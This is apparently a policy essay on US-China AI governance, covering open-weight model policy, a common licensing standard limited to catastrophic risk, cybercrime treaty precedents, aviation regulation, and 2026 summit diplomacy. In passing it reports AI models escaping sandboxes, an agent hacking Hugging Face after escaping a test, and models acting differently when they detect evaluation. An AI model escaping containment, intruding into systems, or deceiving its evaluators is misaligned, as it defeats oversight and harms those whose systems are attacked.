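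US policymakers worry about Chinese open models and want more American ones. In August the White House exempted open models from its voluntary vetting plan, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua reported that the vetting would cover closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and that open models might be reviewed later if they made a breakthrough. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post reports in *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* that two senior House Republicans have also asked him to support low-cost American models. Yet open-weight AI is not on the White House's list of 15 critical technologies,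 as *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes.

The American exemption would be awkward in a negotiation, because Washington could hardly ask China to keep dangerous weights private while exempting American weights from its own tests. A rule that applied to both countries would also limit the American models that Congress wants as an alternative to Qwen.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes openness as a gradient, and Chinese developers have begun to compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Ma reports that MiniMax's M4 model broke cryptographic schemes and escaped from a sandbox in tests, and that MiniMax restricted some of the model's abilities in the public release. The company will offer those abilities separately to a few approved research institutions in China. This may be sensible for safety, but a foreign government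 could see it as China keeping the best hacking tools for itself. A common standard would need to specify who may access a restricted version.

### When does splitting the issues help?

An example with invented numbers shows how leaving content security out of the standard changes the bargaining. Suppose China and the United States each value the catastrophic-risk terms at 4 and no agreement at 0. China also wants a clause that recognises content security as part of safety. The clause is worth 3 to China and −6 to the United States.

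| Text on offer | China | United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk terms alone | 4 | 4 | Both sign |
| Those terms plus recognition, at a cost of 6 to the US | 7 | −2 | The US refuses |
| Those terms plus recognition, at a cost of 2, and disclosure | 5 | 5 | Both sign |
| Catastrophic-risk terms with strict open-weight limits | −1 | 4 | China refuses |
| The same limits plus some access to chips | 3 | 1 | Both sign |

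In the first two rows, the two sides can reach an agreement only if they separate the content clause from the catastrophic-risk terms. This is true whenever one side would lose more from the content clause than it would gain from the catastrophic-risk terms.

If the United States lost only 2 from recognition, it would still gain 2 from the combined text and might sign. China would then have a reason to refuse anything less than the combined text, which gives it 7 instead of 4. China would give up that leverage if it agreed to split the issues.

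The third row adds a clause that the United States wants, requiring developers to disclose political filters to users. It adds 3 to the United States' total and subtracts 2 from China's. If the clauses were considered separately, each government would reject the other's and both would end up with 4. Accepting both clauses would leave each with 5. A firm rule against content terms would prevent this trade.

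In the last two rows, the two sides may value the catastrophic-risk terms differently. If China loses 5 from strict limits on open weights, the narrow text leaves it worse off than no agreement. China might gain 4 and the United States lose 3 from relaxing some chip controls, which would be enough to make China accept the agreement again. Chips would suit this trade unusually well because a developer with more of them could serve more users itself and depend less on open release.

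Negotiators could make such a trade and still limit the licensing standard to catastrophic risk by signing a separate agreement on chips the same day, with each agreement conditional on the other. But a later dispute over chips could then end both agreements.

### Objections to a narrow standard

No such standard exists for anyone to oppose, so the likely objectors are people who have taken positions on related questions, such as the members of the House Select Committee on China. The committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Committee members could object that a common licence would legitimize a censoring state by treating the CAC as a respectable safety regulator.

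Governments have often made safety agreements with rivals whose politics they opposed. Siddiqui and colleagues cite American and Soviet cooperation to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. A licence that covers pathogens and shutdown tests does not imply approval of anything else. Chinese state media could still present it as an endorsement, so the text should state that it implies no view of any country's content law. China could also help by assigning licensing to a technical body that has no role in censorship.

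The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists disinformation, unemployment and human rights violations alongside engineered pandemics, and its supporters might object that the standard drops harms people already suffer. Testing whether a model can help make nerve agents does nothing for a woman rejected by a biased hiring system. The usual answer is that national law can protect her, and that covering such harms in the treaty could prevent any treaty from being agreed. This answer works for someone in Paris, but less well for someone in a country without AI legislation, where nobody would be responsible for addressing the harm. The standard would not prevent a separate agreement on such harms, but diplomats have limited time and might never give much of it to a second agreement.

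Ro Khanna complained that CAISI left a gap in the "safety" of Chinese AI by not publishing propaganda results. His complaint points to a problem with labels, because a buyer who sees that a model is "licensed as safe" may assume that it is accurate, fair and free of propaganda. The House committees add that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

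Most of this is avoidable. The licence should never use the word "safe" on its own, and should state that it does not cover accuracy, bias, privacy or political content. It should also apply to one exact version of a model, so that a company cannot retrain a licensed model and still advertise the original licence. Some buyers will ignore the small print, so public agencies should run their own checks before buying.

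Each side also has reason to fear that the other will later broaden a narrowly written standard. ChinaFile describes critics who expect Beijing to use safety talks to attack export controls. Ma quotes an expert on the Chinese side who warns against using a "security" narrative to push for technological blockades. Governments have similarly disagreed over what "security" means in cyberspace.

The standard could require unanimity to add a new category of risk, while allowing a smaller majority to update the tests. The unanimity rule would protect both sides from unwelcome additions, but it would also let either side block a new category after a real danger appeared. It also wouldn't stop a government from interpreting the existing categories too broadly. A Chinese regulator could treat a model that helps users get around internet censorship as a "cyberattack" risk, and an American one could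 treat a Chinese model's obedience to party officials as "loss of control". Definitions based on casualties, damage and specific tests would leave less room for this than a general promise to keep the standard narrow.

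## How did rival states handle the same dispute over cybersecurity?

For more than two decades, Russia and China have disagreed with Western governments about what "security" means online. Western officials usually talk about cybersecurity, the protection of networks, computers and data from attack. Russia and China have promoted "information security", which also includes protecting society from harmful content. Both definitions cover a worm that shuts down a power station, but only the Russian and Chinese one covers a popular post calling the president a thief.

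A state's choice of word doesn't always reveal its policy. China's Cybersecurity Law uses the narrower word in its English title, but it also forbids using networks to incite subversion.

Alexander Seger used to run the committee behind the Budapest Convention, the cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. In Just Security, a law and policy journal, he traces the broader idea to a doctrine that Vladimir Putin signed in September 2000. One of its aims was to prevent "illegal informational and psychological influences" on the public. In 2009 Russia, China and four Central Asian states agreed to counter information that "distorts the perception of the political system". That wording resembles the political risks in China's filing test for chatbots.

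### Two codes of conduct

The UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (2011) contains a voluntary code of conduct proposed by China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. States would have promised not to use networks for aggression. They would also have promised to help curb information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermined other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment", a phrase that a government could have cited against almost any foreign newspaper.

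The code also asked states not to use their control of core technologies to threaten other countries' security. TC260 later made a version of the same argument when it listed American chip controls as an AI safety risk.

The United States and others rejected the code, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Governance*. Its sponsors, now six, submitted a revised version in January 2015. McKune compares the two versions line by line in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*. The sponsors replaced the phrase about the spiritual and cultural environment with one about ethnic, racial and religious hatred. The first version also required free expression to comply with national law, while the revision instead applies the limits in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty.

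These were real concessions, but the sponsors kept separatism and extremism on the list. They also added a promise not to use networks to interfere in other states' affairs with the aim of undermining their stability, which restored an idea they had removed from another clause. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the SCO member states' initiative* (2015) presented the code as a way to prevent conflict in the "information space", unlike proposals that would merely regulate cyber warfare. The General Assembly never adopted either version.

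### Eleven norms and a failure

Five months later, experts from 20 states, including China, Russia, the United States and Britain, agreed on a report about state behaviour online, as the chair's letter in United Nations (2015) records. It contained eleven voluntary norms:

- Three tell states not to damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency teams or knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory.
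- Three ask them to protect their own infrastructure, keep supply chains secure and report software flaws responsibly.
- Four concern cooperation, including help for a country under attack and care in deciding whom to blame.
- One asks states to respect human rights online.

The norms do not include suppressing harmful information. The experts also avoided both camps' preferred terms and wrote about "information and communications technologies", or ICTs. They could agree partly because they kept to a subject on which their governments' fears overlapped, much as a standard limited to catastrophic risks would.

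They could also agree because the norms were voluntary and nobody would check compliance. In December 2015, six months after the report, hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine. Seger lists the attack among Russian operations, though Moscow has denied responsibility. Russia had accepted a norm against damaging critical infrastructure, but no inspector or tribunal could decide whether it had broken the norm.

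The next group of experts, with 25 members, failed to agree on a report in June 2017, mainly because of a dispute over international law rather than harmful content. The American expert wanted the report to spell out how the law of self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war applied to cyberattacks. Cuba objected publicly that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace, and Russia and China reportedly had similar objections.

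The General Assembly then set up two rival groups, one backed by Russia and the other by the United States. In 2021 both reaffirmed the eleven norms agreed earlier. The experts had found it easier to agree on what states shouldn't do than on what a victim may do in response. Negotiators on an AI licence could expect similar trouble agreeing on suspension and penalties.

### The UN cybercrime treaty

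Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it, and from 2017 promoted a UN treaty to replace it. Russia also changed its term for the problem in successive drafts. *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, notes that Russia used "cybercrime" in 2016, then switched to "information crime" and later objected to "cybercrime". The compromise was a 33-word title that uses both vocabularies and begins "United Nations Convention against Cybercrime".

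During the talks, Russia, China, Iran and India wanted the treaty to punish speech that promoted terrorism or extremism or threatened national security, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*. A coalition of mostly democratic countries kept these offences out. Seger adds that the negotiators copied the core of the treaty from the Budapest Convention, which Russia had hoped to make obsolete. He is not neutral about the Budapest Convention, but the final text supports his account.

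The text in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) requires states to criminalise hacking, interception, damage to data and systems, computer fraud and similar acts. It also includes a few content offences, all sexual: child abuse material, grooming children, and sharing intimate images without consent.

Even this short list caused disagreement. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records a proposal to delete a paragraph that lets states limit the offence to material that shows an existing person or is visual. The proposal failed by 94 votes to 51, with China and Russia voting in favour. Qatar later ratified the treaty but declared itself not bound by the three articles on sexual content, saying they contradicted Islamic law and the country's "social and cultural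 values".

Iran also forced a vote on deleting a human rights clause that bars interpreting the treaty as permitting the suppression of free expression and other freedoms. The proposal failed, with 23 states in favor, 102 against and 26 abstaining. Russia voted for deletion and the United States against, but the camps were not uniform, as China abstained and India voted with Russia.

The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote on 24 December 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime* (2024). It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 72 countries signed it there. Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026) reports that it had 96 signatories by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the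 three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam.

The UN treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. China and Russia have signed but not ratified it, and the United States has not signed. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties to the older Budapest Convention as of June 2026. The rival states have shown that they could agree on a narrow text, but not yet that they will follow it.

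### How a narrow list can still reach speech

Many governments cared more about getting electronic evidence from abroad than about the treaty's list of crimes, and that aim "drove the negotiations", according to Walker and Oliveira (2024) in *The final call*. The treaty goes well beyond its list by requiring states to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Whether an offence counts as serious therefore depends on the sentence set by national law.

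Suppose a country punishes calls for a province's independence with up to five years in prison. A blogger posts such a call and discusses it through an email service based abroad. The treaty does not make the post a crime, but it treats an offense with a maximum sentence of at least four years as a "serious crime", so the blogger's government can use the treaty to request the emails. If the maximum were three years, the government could not do this unless its parliament raised the maximum to four.

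The other country can refuse to help if the post would be legal under its own law, though it may still choose to hand over the emails. It can also refuse if helping would damage its security or other essential interests, and it has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions. It must give reasons for any refusal.

The treaty also requires each state to have powers to collect electronic evidence of *any* crime at home, with no four-year minimum. These include powers to search computers and order companies to hand over data. The power to intercept messages is limited to serious offences, but each state decides which ones. States must respect human rights and proportionality, though their own law sets the detailed safeguards, such as review by a judge.

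Human rights groups therefore argue that the treaty still affects speech, even though its negotiators rejected most speech offences. They expect governments to use routine-looking police requests against dissidents, journalists and security researchers. About a dozen of these groups asked states not to sign. The Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* complains that negotiators deliberately left key definitions open. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that even the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 governments including the United States, warned that governments could misuse the treaty for repression at home and abroad.

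Supporters reply that the treaty gives police a network they can contact at any hour and brings in countries that have never answered requests for evidence. They add that countries can refuse political requests. Britain and Australia signed partly because they thought joining would let them influence how other countries apply the treaty. Seger considers the treaty's safeguards a good precedent for future UN treaties on crime.

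The right to refuse would probably protect the blogger if the email company were in Norway. It would do much less if the company were in another country that jails separatists, because that government would not want to refuse. Those two governments could already share evidence without the treaty, so the treaty would mainly make their cooperation quicker and more respectable. Fidler (2025), in *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention*, similarly finds the treaty close to the Budapest Convention in substance but thinks the procedural differences may be decisive.

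An AI licence could have the same weakness if it required developers to give regulators the records of users suspected of "serious crimes", because national law would again define the crimes.

### The return of content offences

In return for the short list of crimes, the democratic countries agreed to more talks. The resolution that adopted the treaty called for negotiations on a protocol, an additional agreement that could cover more offences. Governments started sending in proposals in 2026, before the treaty had taken effect.

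*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Russia's draft as covering extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content. China's proposal would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. It could also make companies that provide advertising, technical support or payments liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. The proposal brings the dispute over harmful content into AI policy, because someone has to decide which information is false.

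China and Russia have little chance of succeeding quickly. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States called the talks premature. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof that existing law leaves a gap before anyone adds an offence. The treaty also needs at least 60 parties before they can consider adopting a protocol, and it has three. But a meeting in January 2027 will take up the question, so the governments that won the argument in 2024 will have to make it again. A licensing standard that promised later talks on further risks would invite the same campaign.

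### How rivals share the sky

Civil aviation is a more successful precedent, and it includes something close to a common licence. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards. The Soviet Union joined in 1970, during the Cold War, and the People's Republic of China took up its seat a few years later.

Under Article 33 of the convention, a state must accept the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that another member issues for its own aircraft if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum. Article 13 leaves customs and immigration to national law. A customs officer in Beijing may therefore confiscate a passenger's banned book, but the book does not affect the aircraft's airworthiness. A clause that kept political content out of an AI licence would make the same separation.

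ICAO also audits how well governments supervise their own airlines, much like the certifying body that Trager and colleagues proposed for AI.

Three conditions helped make this possible. The first is that crashes are hard to hide. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing all 269 people on board, the news spread worldwide within days. The following year, ICAO's members agreed on an amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Even so, the Soviet Union secretly recovered the flight recorders, and Russia gave the tapes to ICAO's investigators only in 1993.

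Rival states also both lose from accidents. When an American-built Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in 2022 and killed 132 people, Chinese investigators, Boeing and every airline that flew the same type needed to know why. American investigators helped read the flight recorders, but three years later China had still not published a final report.

Finally, inspectors can examine the equipment. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, trace a faulty part by its serial number and check the same aircraft again next year. Governments can allow this without exposing their air forces, because the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft.

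Politics still affects aviation. Taiwan has a busy international airport but no seat at ICAO, because Beijing objects. Regulators also disagree about safety itself, and those free to make their own safety judgements can use them as leverage. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, two days before the United States did, and its airlines resumed passenger flights with it more than two years after American regulators had cleared it. Some observers suspected that the trade dispute had prolonged the delay.

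### How AI compares

| | UN norms of 2015 | UN cybercrime treaty | Civil aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are failures visible? | Often not, and states dispute who is to blame | Usually to the victim | Yes | Often only to the developer |
| Do rivals share the losses? | Rarely, since one state's loss can be another's gain | Mostly, for fraud and child abuse | Yes | Yes for pandemics, less so for hacking |
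| Can outsiders inspect? | No | Only through requests for evidence | Yes | Partly |
| Is it separate from military use? | No | Mostly | Yes | No |

AI has had no equivalent of a plane crash. Much of the evidence about dangerous models comes from tests that developers run and can choose not to publish, so rivals may never hear that a model broke out of a test environment. Aviation regulators also learned from many crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people, while AI regulators can't count on a long series of small disasters before a large one.

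A model is easier to inspect than an aircraft in one respect, because a regulator can test an exact copy of the weights and later check that the developer is still using the same version. But some models behave differently when they detect a test, a problem inspectors don't face with a wing. Engineers also understand why metal cracks far better than anyone understands why a model deceives its evaluators. And anyone can alter an open-weight model after it has passed.

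The lack of a boundary between civil and military use may be an even bigger problem. A government can let foreign inspectors examine an airliner while keeping its bombers secret. But an AI model that helps a company repair its software might also help an intelligence agency break into a foreign network. Both governments would be reluctant to show a rival exactly how good such a model is at hacking, or to accept a limit on that ability.

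Cyber offence is therefore the part of a standard limited to catastrophic risks that most resembles the 2015 norms, which states could accept and then quietly break. Biological weapons are closer to aviation because neither side could expect a pandemic to harm only the other. Loss of control falls somewhere between the two, because neither government would want an AI system that nobody can stop, but each might risk building one if it thought the other was about to do so first.

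## Are different ideas of safety the main obstacle to agreement?

Even if two governments defined safety identically, they could fail to agree because they are racing to build the same dangerous system. They could also fail because neither can check on the other's laboratories, because the United States won't sell China its best chips, or because a president dislikes regulation. The record of AI diplomacy since 2023 gives some evidence of how much each of these obstacles has mattered, and it contains almost no arguments over political content.

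### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Talks should succeed when | Talks should fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas of safety | The text leaves out political content | The parties need a shared definition of "safety" |
| No way to verify compliance | Governments only state principles or exchange information | A promise is worthless unless somebody checks it |
| Commercial and military competition | Both sides would lose from the same accident | One side would give up a lead or lock in a lag |
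| Chip export controls | Washington relaxes the controls | Washington tightens them |
| Domestic politics | Leaders want a success to show at home | Voters, companies or officials oppose limits |

Many results fit several explanations at once. A vague statement about catastrophic risk, for example, may have succeeded because it avoids political content, because it needs no inspectors or because it doesn't require any country to give up a lead. Cases where the explanations lead to different predictions are more useful. Democracies mostly agree that a licence shouldn't depend on loyalty to a ruling party, so if political content were the main obstacle, they should have found it fairly easy to agree on a common licence among themselves, but they haven't done so.

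China has also enforced content rules on AI throughout this period, while its talks with the United States have sometimes produced nothing and sometimes produced results such as a new channel for reporting incidents. Because the rules were in force the whole time, they can't explain why some talks achieved more than others, though they might explain why none have gone further. The same is true of the problem of verification, which nobody has solved.

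### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law. The second point let China keep its content rules without anyone discussing them. But the declaration avoided the other obstacles too, because it created no duties.

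On the summit's second day, Britain, the United States and several other governments agreed with leading AI companies on testing models before release. China took no part. The British organisers spoke of "like-minded" governments, which could mean governments that shared democratic values, military alliances or a wish to keep test results from a rival. Different ideas of safety may have contributed to China's absence, but the phrase is too vague to show it.

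American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI, but issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, which might have included surveillance or propaganda, while the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions. The Chinese complaint fits the chip explanation well. The two governments held no second round under President Biden.

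Export controls on chips made the Geneva talks unpleasant, but they didn't prevent every kind of agreement. Each government supported the other's AI resolution at the UN that year, while the same controls were in force. The American resolution was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the Chinese one was about helping countries with less AI capacity. Neither was binding or covered military uses.

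In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The reported obstacles to this seemingly uncontroversial agreement had nothing to do with censorship. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), it was hard to obtain because Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

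The nuclear statement also shows that governments can make promises without being able to verify each other's compliance, since American inspectors can't examine the software in a Chinese command centre. This promise may have been possible because neither side would gain much competitive advantage from letting software launch missiles, and both could be destroyed if it misread a radar signal.

### Paris, Shanghai and the standards bodies

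At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and France signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. If the main division were between Chinese and Western ideas of safety, Britain and France should have been on the same side.

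China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai that July and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan called for safety assessments and shared technical standards, but also for open-source AI, computing infrastructure and respect for national sovereignty. Respect for sovereignty would protect the filing test from foreign criticism, while open-source AI and computing infrastructure would appeal to governments that want access to AI more than they fear losing control of it.

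The American response is the best documented case of values obstructing agreement. The White House's AI Action Plan, published three days earlier, had complained that international bodies promoted burdensome rules and cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and called for the United States to counter Chinese influence in these bodies. The United States was objecting to regulation and a rival's power as well as to values, and some of the values it disliked came from its allies.

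*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China launched the organisation in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. An Asia Times article mentions partnerships with 28 nations, a count that probably excludes China. China presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving a few American companies in charge.

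Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". This is largely a complaint about chip controls, and perhaps also about rules that would favour a few leading closed models over open ones. A country can object to both without sharing Beijing's views on censorship, so support for the organisation is weak evidence that a country accepts the Chinese idea of safety.

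China has also become more active in the bodies that write international technical standards. Its market regulator says China has led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Of these, 29 are general standards on subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and the other 49 are for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator's count doesn't separate finished standards from drafts.

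International standards are usually voluntary, but they can affect law because world trade rules encourage governments to base their technical regulations on them. A country that writes the first draft can make its own companies' methods the norm. This gives American officials a reason to worry about Chinese influence even over a standard for factory robots.

The standards work also suggests that engineers from rival states can cooperate without agreeing about free speech. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two largest general standards organisations, has an American secretariat and held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. Political content may re-enter standards work through a guideline on the risks of generative AI that China has developed with several other countries. Xinhua lists deepfakes and model "poisoning" among those risks. Poisoning, the corruption of a model's training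 data, is mostly a technical problem, but a deepfake of a president could be fraud or satire.

### The road to the September summit

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from DigiChina, a forum of specialists on US-China technology ties, called the promise of the newly announced channels "uncertain".

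By September, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That summer an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Tsinghua CISS cited the escape as a reason the two countries needed to keep talking. It also complained that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda for the dialogue, which left the Americans to shape much of it. China had not publicly said that it wanted to discuss content security.

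Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of the invitation. Asia Times reports that they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

The American position was hard to follow that week. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House and called for AI to remain "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

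But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue, though it was only the first under Trump. Bessent and He also led the trade talks, so they could easily have linked AI to tariffs or chips, but there is no public evidence that they did.

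Each government published its own account of what the summit produced. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures in a fact sheet.

The US and Chinese governments disagreed about what to call the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that according to the White House both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the English version of China's list says "AI" throughout. The two governments could set up the same dialogue under different names because they don't have to apply a legal definition to hold a meeting, whereas they would have to apply one to issue a licence.

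### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit of Pacific economies. This time the most ambitious claims about AI came from officials speaking to the press.

| Subject | China's written account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Xi called for it | Not a reported American commitment |
| Humans in military decisions | Not mentioned | Bessent said the leaders had agreed on it |
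| "Joint guardrails" | Not mentioned | Trump said both sides saw a need for some |

The phrase "joint guardrails" comes from Trump, who gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). At the same talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Both remarks could be sincere if by "guardrails" he meant something like the incident channel. He may also not have had anything particular in mind.

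The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes the call for human control to Xi and doesn't describe it as an agreement. It covers AI in one sentence and doesn't mention the dialogue due that month. It raises Taiwan immediately afterwards as a separate matter and doesn't suggest that AI models should describe the island in any particular way.

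Bessent described a more specific agreement on American television the next day. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

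Much would depend on how the terms were defined. A human might be "involved" by choosing every target, by approving a list of a thousand targets in ten seconds, or by switching on a swarm of drones that then operates unsupervised. "Major" could exclude anything smaller than an invasion. If Bessent's account is right, the leaders did not settle these questions of definition, none of which is about political content.

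The chip explanation fits this case poorly. Three days before the meeting, Washington had announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The controls didn't prevent the meeting or, if Bessent is right, the military understanding. The dispute continued, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed chips and export controls among the main unresolved issues.

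Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because China was building up its own chip industry. If so, permission to buy more H200s might not persuade Beijing to accept strict limits on open-weight models. Beijing would probably want better chips, which Washington is less willing to let China buy.

### Can the two sides reach a narrow agreement?

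Some of the optimism comes from people who have kept talks going for years. Brookings (2026) describes its unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University as sustained by "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Participants continued to meet during periods of high tension because both countries thought AI could cause unintended escalation. Experts in unofficial talks can test ideas before governments settle their positions, but they can't commit either government.

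Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Roytburg observes that the safety regime favoured by the big American companies would be easiest for a few rich firms to comply with. That justifies examining the companies' proposals closely, but it doesn't make a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons a bad idea.

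*AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, CEPA, 2026) was more pessimistic, advising readers before the September summit to "expect little agreement". That was mostly right. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs, though the analysts it cited thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported a similar division between shared risk and looming competition.

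A stronger pessimistic view, that Chinese officials talk about safety only to get chips, fits the record less well. If it were true, we would expect China to have refused the incident channel until Washington relaxed its chip controls, which was one of Xi's main requests. Instead, China accepted the channel without any announced concession on chips. A sceptic could reply that Beijing gave up almost nothing by accepting and looks responsible for having done so. The same doubt applies to the *Qiushi* essay.

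Trump's policy leaves room for an agreement to exchange information, since his own Treasury secretary proposed the incident channel. But his speeches seem to rule out an international regulator, and probably a binding common licence. Domestic politics explains the gap between the speeches and the negotiations better than different ideas of safety do, because a president who has promised voters to beat China can announce a hotline far more easily than a treaty that limits American companies.

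Domestic politics could also undo what the leaders have agreed. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect political changes in Washington, the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the relationship. Much less is known about disagreements inside the Chinese government, so it is easy to exaggerate how consistent Beijing is.

### How much do definitions matter?

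If China abolished its filing test, a common licensing standard would be only a little closer. The US government would still have no reliable way to find out whether a Chinese laboratory was hiding a dangerous model, Trump would still oppose global regulation, and the Chinese government would still want better chips.

Suppose instead that inspectors could reliably check every large training run in both countries, while China kept all its content rules. Companies could no longer cheat easily, so each government would have less reason to fear that its restraint would help its rival. The leading country might still refuse to slow down, but a shared limit on biological weapons would look much more realistic. This comparison suggests that verification and competition are bigger obstacles than censorship.

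These judgements concern a handful of meetings whose negotiating records are not public. Every text the two governments have agreed on required little of either and included no inspections. This fits the verification explanation but doesn't properly test it, because neither government is publicly known to have offered the other a commitment that included inspections.

Political content might also seem unimportant because people deliberately avoid discussing it. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, by Siddiqui and colleagues, leaves out topics likely to be too sensitive, according to Oxford's summary of the study. Diplomats may do the same. Still, China openly pushed for content rules in the cybersecurity talks, and there is no public sign that it has asked for anything similar in its AI talks with the United States.

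The two ideas of safety may finally conflict over the incident channel. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent had proposed a mechanism for incidents related to national security, but both governments' announcements refer only to "incidents". The change may have been just a drafting choice. It may also have avoided an argument, because the Chinese content standard puts harming the national image in the same category as endangering national security.

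If an American AI agent escaped a test environment and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in both countries would probably call it an AI incident. But if an American model produced a false story about a bank in Shanghai and customers rushed to withdraw their savings, Chinese officials might use the channel and expect help in removing the story. American officials could reply that a false story is not an AI safety incident, whatever damage it did. The two governments could prevent this dispute by agreeing on a list of technical events, such as stolen model weights and escapes from test environments, and handling false stories elsewhere.
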